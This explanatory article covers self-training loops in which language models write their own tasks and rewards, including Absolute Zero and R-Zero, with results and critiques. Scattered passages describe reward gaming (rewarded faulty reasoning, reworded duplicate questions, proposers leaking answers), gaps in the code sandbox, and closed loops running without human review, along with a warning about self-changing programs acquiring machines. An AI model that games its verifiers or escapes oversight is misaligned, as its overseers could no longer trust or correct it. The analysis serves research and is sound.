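# Locally run self-training loops: models that generate their own tasks and rewards

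## What a self-training loop is and what it means to run one locally

A self-training loop is a cycle in which a language model generates practice tasks and attempts them, some check scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model based on the scores. Since 2025, several research groups have published code for such loops. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the code and a model, start a run, and leave it going with little or no outside data.

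In one turn of a loop, a model might be asked to write a short Python function and an input for it. The model writes a function that removes duplicates from a list and adds up what remains, with the list 3, 3, 5 as the input. The computer runs the function and stores the result, 8. Next, the model gets the function and the list without the result, and has to predict what the function returns. It tries four times, writing out its reasoning each time. In three attempts it counts the 3 twice and answers 11, and in the other it answers 8. A few lines of ordinary code compare each answer with the stored result and give 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. The training program then adjusts the model slightly, making text like the successful attempt more probable and text like the other three less probable. The loop then repeats with another function. The numbers here are made up, but Zhao,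 Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks of this kind in *Absolute Zero*.

The nudge changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text, or token. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights. A loop starts from a pretrained model, called the base model. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model; Zhao and colleagues started from two such families, Qwen and Llama. Because a model picks each token partly at random, it can attempt the same task several times with different results. Each sampled attempt is a rollout, and its score is the reward. The verifier determines whether an attempt counts as correct (in the example, it is Python and a line of comparison). Reinforcement learning is training by reward, without showing the system what a good performance looks like.

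### From a score to a change in the weights

The usual method is the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model viewed as a rule for choosing what to write next. For any text that the model has produced, calculus gives the direction in which to move every weight so as to make that text more probable. The training program works out this direction for each rollout, multiplies it by a number that expresses how good the rollout was, averages over the rollouts, and takes a small step:

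change in weights = step size × average of (A × direction that makes the rollout more probable)

The number A is the advantage. A positive A makes the rollout more probable, and a negative A makes it less so. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a version that many later projects adopted, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same task:

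A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. In the example the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25, with the success 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), it is 0.433, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Some software divides by one less than the number of rollouts, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards among the factors that affect the estimate. Under either convention the four advantages add up to zero, and training pushes three times as hard towards the success as away from each failure. If three of the four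 rollouts had succeeded, training would push weakly towards each success and strongly away from the failure.

If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with uniform scores contributes almost nothing to the update, even if every rollout was wrong. Much of the design of self-training loops follows from this property. A loop that generates its own tasks has to keep producing ones that the model gets right only some of the time, or the training stops having any effect.

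In the basic version of the formula, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning reinforces that reasoning too. The method also does not check whether the reward is correct, so errors in the verifier affect the weight updates.

Two mechanisms keep single updates from doing much damage. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the model produced the rollout. A penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, a step size of one millionth and a penalty weight of 0.04, which gives some idea of how small the updates are. Other loops vary the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, take the mean and standard deviation over all rollouts of the same role and task type instead of over the rollouts on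 a single question.

### Who supplies the tasks, the answers and the rewards

All of this machinery is also used outside self-training. A self-training loop differs from older ways of training a language model in how little people contribute in each iteration.

| Method | Tasks | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People | People, usually with worked reasoning | None; the model imitates the examples |
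| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | People | People, or tests that people wrote | A program checks the model's answer |
| Label-free training | People | The model, by majority vote | Agreement with the vote |
| Self-training loop | The model | A program run on the model's task, or the model itself | A program, a vote or a judging model |

In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model can replace the people. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of the next row. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its developers used no human reasoning examples. They used rules to reward the model for matching a known answer or producing code that ran correctly, and also for following the required format. People still had to collect the problems.

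Label-free training also removes the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, used the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, or stand-in for the true answer, and gave a reward of 1 to every rollout that matched it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, after training on the competition's own questions with the answers removed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure lowered that model's score from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Majority voting is useful only where the model's most common answer tends to be right, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when it is.

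The last row of the table covers a range of arrangements. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several, including Absolute Zero, which uses code execution to determine what is correct, and R-Zero, which has the model write mathematical questions and rewards it for finding ones on which its own attempts give different answers. Other projects use some outside material. R-Few uses some labelled examples, and SPICE draws its questions and reference answers from documents.

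"Zero data", a phrase that some of these projects use, means that nobody supplies practice problems. People still write the prompts, the reward formula and the verifier, and the base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) try to do without that text too, by starting from random weights. One model writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and another learns to predict the bytes that those programs print. The learner's error on natural data, which neither model was trained on, falls predictably as the computation grows. This result is surprising, but they present it as an initial proof of concept, and the loops that people can download today all start from a pretrained model.

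The main elements of self-training loops long predate language models. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, built on his work on "curious" agents from the 1990s and described a program that searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver. The old solver must fail at the task, and the new one must succeed while still being able to do everything learned before. Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, ran this with a small neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which showed how well self-generated practice can work when the check is perfect. It started from random weights and the rules of the game, and within four hours of playing itself it had overtaken Stockfish, then a leading chess program, though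 with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. But people picked the games, the rules determined the score, and the skill did not transfer. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied self-training to language. Their model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers, trained on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated. On a test of common sense it scored 72.5 percent, about level with a model thirty times its size. The model could not learn from questions it never solved, so they added a step in which it saw the answer and reasoned backwards. They chose GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, because its weights and training code were public.

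### Changing the weights, changing the surroundings, changing the check

People use "self-improvement" for much more than training. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools in repeated steps, may keep notes on past mistakes, rewrite its own prompt, or build up a library of scripts, all with its weights frozen. These are changes to the harness, the field's word for everything around the model. A self-training loop changes the weights, so what it taught the model is still there after someone copies the weights to another computer and starts the model with an empty prompt, but the agent's notes are not. Some loops store their changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the original ones, which counts as changing the weights as long as the adapter is copied too.

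A person can see what has changed in notes, prompts and scripts by comparing them with an earlier version. A weight update changes a great many numbers, and the practical way to find out what it did is to test the model.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, build this difference into a map of the research. They sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves:

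- its behaviour in use, including its harness and any weight updates made on the spot (393 papers)
- its weights, in a training phase (340)
- the evaluator that defines "better" (318)
- the research process itself (139)

The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. Self-training loops belong mostly with the 340. The survey dates 74 percent of the papers to 2026, partly because its search methods favoured recent work. Even in the less skewed part of the collection, output rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 papers in the second quarter of 2026. One person classified the papers, and the survey describes its collection as a sample, so the proportions are approximate.

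The survey puts most weight on a different distinction. In what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed check outside itself. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery by which it improves, and no fixed outside check remains. Nearly all the papers they found study the bounded kind.

A loop that trains on Python tasks is bounded in this sense. The tasks and the model change from week to week, but the interpreter gives the same output for the same program throughout. A loop that votes on its own answers is harder to classify. The majority-vote rule stays fixed in the code, but which answers it accepts as correct depends on the weights, which change at every turn of the loop. Zuo and colleagues found that, on one set of mathematics problems, the majority answers became more accurate as training went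 on, so the model was learning from better labels than it had started with. The rule doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the loop rewards the majority answer even when it is wrong. Such a loop has no fixed outside check, but it doesn't redesign its criteria either, so it seems fairest to place it between the survey's two categories.

### Locally run, and unobserved in two senses

A loop runs locally when the user owns or rents the hardware and no model provider is in a position to see the run. The contrast is with training through a company's own service. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model that way sends the examples to the company's servers, and the company keeps the resulting weights. With an open-weight model the provider's part can end at the download. (A cloud firm that rents out the machine is a separate party and may have a partial view of its own.)

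Saying that "nobody observes" such a loop can mean that the company that released the model cannot see it. A local set-up sends that company no prompts, rollouts or new weights, regardless of how careful the user is.

It can also mean that the person running the loop is not watching it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that the learning loop runs fully automatically once deployed. Chen and colleagues grade systems by who validates each improvement. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal drives the changes and a person audits the outcome. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Their clearest example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which adjusted the training data and recipe of a 30-billion-parameter model over four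 rounds and several weeks. People set the objective but were not involved in the loop itself.

Most published work falls in the middle grade, where a person audits the outcome. It provides limited evidence about unwatched runs, because somebody has examined any run that appears in a paper.

Either of the two senses can easily apply without the other. A hobbyist may read every task that a model writes on a machine the provider will never see. A company may train its own model on its own cluster, with full access to every log, and have nobody reading them. Schmidhuber warned about the combination in 2011, advising against running a general version of his problem-inventing program in an uncontrolled situation, such as a network of computers where it could acquire more machines, because it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict.

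## Tasks the model writes and a computer checks

The duplicate-removing function in the earlier example follows the pattern of the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which Zhao and colleagues built to test training without outside practice problems. They posted it in May 2025, presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and released their code, training logs and models. andrewzh's collection *Absolute Zero Reasoner* (2025), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, holds five sets of trained weights, ranging in size from 3B to 14B.

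### One program, three kinds of question

AZR builds every task from a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The solver gets part of this triplet and has to supply the rest.

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it.
- Induction: the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short message, and writes a program that fits them.

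Python checks deduction answers as in the earlier example. For abduction, many inputs can produce the same output, so Python runs the program on the solver's input and checks that the output is correct. For induction, it runs the solver's program on all the input-output pairs, half of which the solver never saw. A program that only lists the visible cases in if-statements will fail on the hidden ones.

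In one induction task that Zhao and colleagues print, the hidden program replaces the numbers in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0 and 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. The proposer wrote ten lists as inputs and a message that only asked the solver to work out the rule. The solver gets the message and the first five lists with their totals: [0] gives 2, [1, 2, 3] gives 4, [4, 1] gives 7, [2, 1, 0] gives 6, and [3, 0, 2, 4] gives 7. A solver that guesses the general form of the rule can treat these as five equations in five unknowns, whose only solution is the original set of replacements.

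### From one line of code to a growing store of tasks

The loop needs some triplets before it can begin. Zhao and colleagues supplied one, built on the identity function, which returns its input, though they note that the base model could have started without it. With this triplet as the example in its prompt, the base model writes programs and inputs, and the valid ones become examples for later prompts. This continues until the store holds four times the batch size, or 256 triplets at their setting of 64 tasks per batch. The weights do not change during this phase.

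From then on the loop keeps a buffer, or store of past tasks, for each kind of question. To get a new deduction or abduction task, it puts six randomly chosen past triplets in the prompt and has the model write something different. For an induction task, it picks a program from the other two buffers and has the model write new inputs and a message. Every valid task goes into its buffer, however easy or hard the solver finds it. If a round yields too few valid tasks, the loop fills the gap with old ones.

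AZR uses three checks to decide whether a new program is valid and its task can enter training. First, the program has to run on its input without an error and return something. Second, it must not use any of 15 banned Python modules and functions, including `random`, `time`, `threading` and `subprocess`. Third, it has to return the same output twice, since a program that depends on chance or the clock has no fixed answer to mark against. Running the program twice takes little compute, but it can't fully confirm that the output is fixed. The printed code calls the function twice within a single session, so it could miss a program whose output changes only when Python restarts.

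The second check matters to anyone running the loop at home, because the interpreter executes whatever the model writes. Zhao and colleagues mention `shutil`, a module that can delete whole folders, as a banned package, but their printed list omits it, along with Python's built-in command for opening files. The prompt tells the model not to read files or use the network, but a prompt cannot enforce this. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the code through an online service such as E2B for better safety, though this lets another company see part of an otherwise private run.

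### What running a program can settle

The interpreter can be much more accurate than a majority vote. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to video reasoning and gets its labels by running code, calculated that majority voting would have mislabeled 52.5 percent of 7,420 groups of attempts.

Running a program shows what it does, but not whether it does what it should. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) connects this to a known problem in software testing. When a language model writes tests for existing code, it tends to copy the code's faults into the tests. The paper cites a finding that such tests catch 14 percent of faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written independently of the code.

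In one of AZR's abduction tasks, the proposer planned in its reasoning to write a function that would rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list. The function it wrote uses only the length of the list, so any list of twenty items gives the printed output. AZR's checks would pass such a program because it runs and returns the same output each time it is given the same input. This mismatch does little harm in deduction and abduction, where the solver can read the program and the question is only what it does. Induction is more vulnerable because the solver relies partly on the proposer's message, and no check compares the message with the program.

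The printed examples also include an answer that was rewarded despite faulty reasoning. In one induction task, the solver's reasoning includes the claim that some of the task's outputs must be wrong, and it changes the output for the list [5] from 5 to 0. The program it finally submits still returns the correct output, 5, and passes.

### What the proposer earns

Without some incentive, a proposer could keep writing trivial functions. AZR therefore pays it a learnability reward, a score that is high for tasks the solver gets right only some of the time. The solver attempts each new task several times, and if s is the share of attempts that succeed, then:

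proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each task eight times. If it succeeds twice, the success rate s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If it succeeds seven times, the proposer earns 0.125. The proposer earns nothing if the solver fails or succeeds on all eight attempts. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right exactly once.

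This looks like a reward for writing tasks that are almost impossible, but chance pulls the other way. If the solver's true success rate on a task is 5 percent, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three, and the proposer will get nothing. For a task with a true success rate of p, the average reward works out as:

average reward = 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The average reward peaks at about 0.65 when p is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the task right roughly a quarter of the time. If the solver made more attempts per task, the peak would move towards harder tasks, because the solver would be more likely to succeed at least once.

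The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer that breaks the format. A proposal that fails the checks also counts as a format error. Zhao and colleagues describe the roles as mildly adversarial, in that when one earns more, the other often earns less. They aren't fully opposed, since the proposer earns nothing for tasks that the solver can never do.

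### One task from start to finish

In another task from the paper, the proposer wrote a function that takes a list of numbers and a target. The function keeps a running total, looks for two totals whose difference equals the target, and returns the earlier one. When run in Python on the proposer's input, it returned 1.

The solver then received the function and the output 1, and had to find an input. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, which fails because the running totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2. After several more failures it tried [2, −1, 1], again with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the function returns the earlier one, 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer is correct because it also produces the output 1.

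Zhao and colleagues do not give the rewards for this task, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the solver succeeded in two of the eight attempts used to measure difficulty, which earns the proposer 0.75. If the abduction proposals in that batch earned 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, this one has an advantage of (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 1.5, and training makes proposals like it more likely. Suppose also that half of the solver's abduction attempts in the batch were right and half were wrong but well formatted. Their mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.75, which gives each right attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. One model plays both roles, so both updates change the same weights.

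AZR compares rewards within six groups, one for each combination of two roles and three task types, and each group has its own mean and standard deviation. With a single mean, a task type with generally low rewards would get mostly negative advantages, even for its better attempts. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, which would not work here because the published settings give the solver only one training attempt per task, apart from the eight that measure difficulty. A task that the solver always fails has no influence on the weights under GRPO, but in AZR a failure on it still scores below the batch average, so training makes the failed answer less likely. Zhao and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which removes one of the two limits on the updates.

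### Results on problems that people wrote

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which the loop used for practice. The overall score is the average of the programming average and the mathematics average. The "Coder" models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
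|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

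The averages for the general 14B model come from its scores on the nine separate tests. One table in the paper lists the 7B coder model's gain as 10.5, but the paper's text and a later web page by Zhao and colleagues both give 10.2, which matches the scores.

Most surprisingly, the 7B coder model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on short Python programs. Models that other groups had trained on programming problems written by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that AZR teaches reasoning that carries over to other fields.

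They also conclude that larger models gain more, but the evidence for this is limited. Among the coder models, the overall gain grows with size, from 5.7 to 10.2 to 13.2 points, and all of that growth comes from mathematics. The programming gains show no upward trend (3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points). In the general Qwen2.5 models, doubling the size from 7B to 14B adds only one point to the gain.

The Llama model gained least. It started with almost no ability in mathematics, and it also gained less than it did in an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained it on problems from people and raised its overall score by 4.5 points. (In this run Zhao and colleagues also noticed some alarming passages of reasoning, which they called the "uh-oh moment".)

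AZR can compete with models trained on tens of thousands of human examples, but whether it beats them depends on the starting model. The claim that it does, which drew the most attention, compares AZR's 7B coder model, with an overall score of 50.4, to the best of those rivals, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 problems and scored 48.6. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general 7B model, and AZR scored 46.8 from that starting point. AZR's lead is larger among models that started from the 7B coder, where the best AceCoder model, trained on 22,000 programming examples, scored 44.3. AZR's general 7B model also almost exactly matched Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 46.7 after training on more than a million examples. That is impressive for a loop with no problem set, but it doesn't show how much of the gain was new ability.

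Some scores are based on very few questions. AIME 2024 has 30, so the 7B coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 percent means it solved six problems instead of two. Zhao and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show how much they would vary between training runs. Not every score rose. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the general 14B model fell from 78.0 to 70.7 percent.

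Another problem is that the Qwen models may have seen the older mathematics tests before. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 was good at reconstructing the ends of questions from older tests, while a Llama model almost never could. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated the same problem on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, three of the six mathematics tests in AZR's average. Familiar questions would help a model before the loop as well as after it, so they don't explain the gains by themselves. But training could make it easier for a model to produce answers it had half memorised. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after Qwen2.5 was released. On its 30 questions, the 7B coder model went from one correct answer to three, and the 14B coder model from none to six. These numbers are small, but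 they suggest that memory can't explain all of the gains.

In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes an early outside replication, in which a team of three rebuilt the loop in about five days as a course project. The original 7B run had taken about 60 hours on four A800 graphics processors, so the team used a 3B model and replaced general Python functions with a single family of problems about prime numbers. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds. For the first 180 rounds, however, the model could not reliably format its proposals correctly, and the solver practised on problems prepared in advance whenever a proposal failed. Accuracy dropped once the proposals became valid. Most of the gain therefore came before the model was really setting its own tasks, which makes the replication less informative than the overall gain suggests. Wingard suspected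 that accuracy would recover in a longer run, but the team did not have time to try one.

### Which parts of the loop do the work

Zhao and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing parts one at a time and retraining the general 7B model, which scores 39.8 before any training.

| Version of the loop | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
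| Proposer untrained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

The second row shows that removing the learnability reward lowers the score by only 1.4 points. A loop that trains only the solver, and simply prompts the model for new tasks, still achieves 5.6 of the full design's 7.0-point gain. Showing the proposer past tasks and asking for something different matters about twice as much as training it. Zhao and colleagues say that proposer training may not be the most critical factor for now, and suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other when they share weights.

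The proposer still changed during that experiment. *CompassPlay* (2026), which sets up the same comparison on the 7B coder model, notes that the proposals come from the shared weights, which change as the solver learns. The table therefore shows the effect of giving the proposer no reward of its own, not the effect of having a frozen model write all the tasks. The difference of 1.4 points is also hard to tell from chance, because each version has only one score and no repeated runs.

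*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty reward. The proposer gets a higher reward for a task if training on it would move the weights in a similar direction to training on 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. This is reasonable because a task can be hard without teaching anything useful. However, the method needs a small amount of outside data, which AZR was designed to avoid.

Zhao and colleagues also list changes that did not help. They tried requiring new programs to build on old ones, hoping to make tasks progressively harder, but the model often just wrote a program that called the old one and returned its result. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference, and in the standard loop complexity and variety rose without them. When they chose recent tasks as examples instead of sampling from the whole buffer, performance showed signs of collapse,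 meaning a lasting fall as training continues.

Two other experiments removed information that the proposer gives the solver. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the proposer's code comments sometimes explained what the function did, so they removed the comments to make the tasks harder. Performance fell significantly. They think the comments act as hints that let the solver complete some tasks it otherwise couldn't. They also found that some programs contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance as well, and the final version leaves them in. They argue that the solver still has to reason to reach an answer that is visible in the code, which may be true. But a task's measured success rate then depends partly on how much the proposer gives away, and the proposer's reward depends on that rate.

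### How much of "zero data" is true

The paper's title includes the phrase "zero data", and the first version of its abstract described a model that improves "without relying on any external data". In the NeurIPS version, Zhao and colleagues narrowed this phrase to "any external human or distillation data" (distillation is training on a stronger model's output), but a later sentence in the abstract still describes AZR as "trained entirely without external data". Other researchers have adopted the broader reading. *SPADE* (2026), for example, lists AZR among "fully data-free methods".

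A commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, objected that AZR starts from Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. NVIDIA's page for one of the coder models, *qwen / qwen2.5-coder-7b-instruct*, gives a figure of 5.5 trillion tokens, including source code and synthetic data. Such a model can draw on all of that training when it invents a programming task.

AZR's results support the objection. The same loop with the same settings added 10.2 points to the 7B coder model and 3.2 to Llama. If the improvement came only from the self-written tasks, the starting model should matter much less.

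People also shaped the tasks in ways other than supplying data. They chose Python as the subject, defined the three kinds of question and listed the banned modules. In long prompts, they asked the model for programs that need many steps of reasoning and suggested using trees, heaps, graphs, recursion, backtracking and dynamic programming. Zhao and colleagues cite dynamic programming as an example of the variety in the model's programs, but the prompt had suggested it by name.

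Replies in the same Hacker News discussion defended the paper. One commenter argued that everybody now takes the first stage of training for granted, and that the interesting question is what happens afterwards. Another thought the advance was doing without human-labelled reasoning. This is close to the paper's most careful statement, which takes "zero" from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without worked solutions, and adds "absolute" because the new method also does without supplied problems and answers.

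In that sense, the claim is accurate. After pretraining, nobody gave AZR any practice problems, reference answers or examples of good reasoning, apart from the identity function. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether human material would help at the start by filling the first buffer with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model did better on programming tests early in the run, but it levelled off at about the same score as it did without the LeetCode programs, and its mathematics score was lower.

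## Loops in which the model also supplies the answers or the scores

AZR always has a correct answer to check against, because Python computes one. Most subjects have no program that can do this. A geometry problem invented by a model comes with no stored answer, and a request for career advice has no single right answer. For tasks like these, a self-training loop has to get its reward from a language model, usually the one in training. Some loops count how often the model's answers agree, some measure how confident the model is, and some have a model grade the work.

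### R-Zero: two copies of a model and a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a voting loop that several later projects use as their baseline. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer (called the Challenger) and a solver. Each copy then has its own weights, whereas in AZR one model plays both roles. Huang and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

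The two copies take turns training. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver's weights stay fixed, then writes 8,000 questions. A data gate discards the unsuitable ones, and the solver trains on the rest for 15 steps. The main results come from three iterations of this cycle. All the questions are mathematical, because short mathematical answers are easy to compare. The proposer's prompt calls for a new competition problem that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve.

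The prompt also asks for the answer, but the solver does not train on it. Instead, the solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, then:

uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

When five of the ten answers agree, p is 0.5 and the proposer receives the maximum reward of 1. When eight agree, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and when all ten agree, it is 0. If all ten answers differ, the most frequent answer appears once, so p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

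Huang and colleagues justify the formula's peak at one half by citing a result that the room for improvement on a question is at least proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. In that result, p is the chance of a correct answer, but in R-Zero it only measures agreement among the solver's answers. A question therefore also earns the full reward if the solver gives the same wrong answer five times out of ten.

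A proposer could exploit this formula by repeatedly rewording one good question. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in a batch by their shared word sequences and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. If 32 of 128 questions are close variants, each loses 0.25, so a variant with five agreeing answers earns 0.75 instead of 1. Because the penalty compares only wording, it can miss two questions that describe the same problem in different words.

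The data gate keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver has little left to learn from questions with more agreement, and those with less are often ambiguous or have an unreliable vote. The solver then trains with GRPO against the stored pseudo-labels.

### What R-Zero gained

Huang and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of mathematics problems and three sets of general reasoning questions. Their table includes results for AZR's method on the same base models and for a version of R-Zero with an untrained proposer.

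| | 4B, mathematics | 4B, general | 8B, mathematics | 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 42.57 | 26.34 | 48.64 | 31.98 |
| Untrained proposer | 45.01 | 28.52 | 52.10 | 31.29 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.42 | 29.33 | 52.68 | 34.40 |
| R-Zero | 49.93 | 31.15 | 53.72 | 34.50 |

According to the table, R-Zero added 7.36 points in mathematics to the 4B model and 5.08 to the 8B model. Other parts of the paper's fourth version give different gains, with 6.49 points for the 4B model in the abstract and 5.51 for the 8B model in the text. The table is more reliable because its averages match the scores on the separate tests. The discrepancy is larger for general reasoning, where the abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points for the 4B model and the table only 4.81.

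Training the proposer mattered more than it did in AZR, at least for the smaller model. It accounts for 4.92 points of the 4B model's 7.36-point gain in mathematics, and for 1.62 points of the 8B model's 5.08-point gain. The data gate mattered most outside mathematics. Without it, the 4B model's general score was 26.69, barely above where it started. Two models built on Llama gained less in mathematics, 2.7 and 2.1 points. Llama also gained less with AZR.

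Most of these tests are mathematical, and R-Zero practised mathematics while Absolute Zero practised short programs. This helps explain why R-Zero leads even though it takes its answers from a vote, which is far less reliable than Absolute Zero's method of running Python. On the general questions, the two 8B models are practically level.

Huang and colleagues also trained the 4B model on problems with human-supplied answers. It averaged 50.55 in mathematics and 32.08 in general reasoning on the same tests. R-Zero, which used no supplied answers, came within a point of both scores. Training on a mix of the two kinds of data gave 51.03 and 33.13. Differences this small could be due to chance, but running R-Zero first and then training on labelled problems worked better still, beating labelled problems alone by 2.35 points.

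### How the pseudo-labels get worse

These gains don't last. To find out why, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the three iterations and treated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The solver from the first iteration scored 59 percent on the first set of questions and 47 percent on the third, so the proposer had learned to write harder problems. The harder problems also made the votes less accurate, and the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79 percent to 69 and then 63 percent.

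A second test used 500 questions, with Google's Gemini supplying the correct answers, and showed a steeper fall. It also covered a fourth iteration and a version of the loop in which one model plays both roles. The scores are averages on the mathematics tests for the 4B model.

| Iteration | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
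| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

By the third iteration, 63 percent of the labels were correct according to one test and 48.8 percent according to the other. Each test relies on another language model to judge correctness, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it clearly fell over the iterations.

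With two models, the score peaks in the third iteration and then drops by 2.6 points, whereas with one model it peaks in the first and then falls. The AZR team had suspected that setting questions and answering them interfere with each other when both roles share weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about its answers to questions it set itself, which would explain why the single model's votes were less accurate from the start.

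Model size also made a difference. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first iteration, while the 4B model kept improving until the third. The smaller model's labels were hardly worse. In the second iteration, 53.4 percent of them were correct, but its score was already falling. The 4B model was still improving in the third iteration with only 48.8 percent correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label noise alone does not explain the decline, and suspect that training a model on its own output makes it less varied or amplifies its biases.

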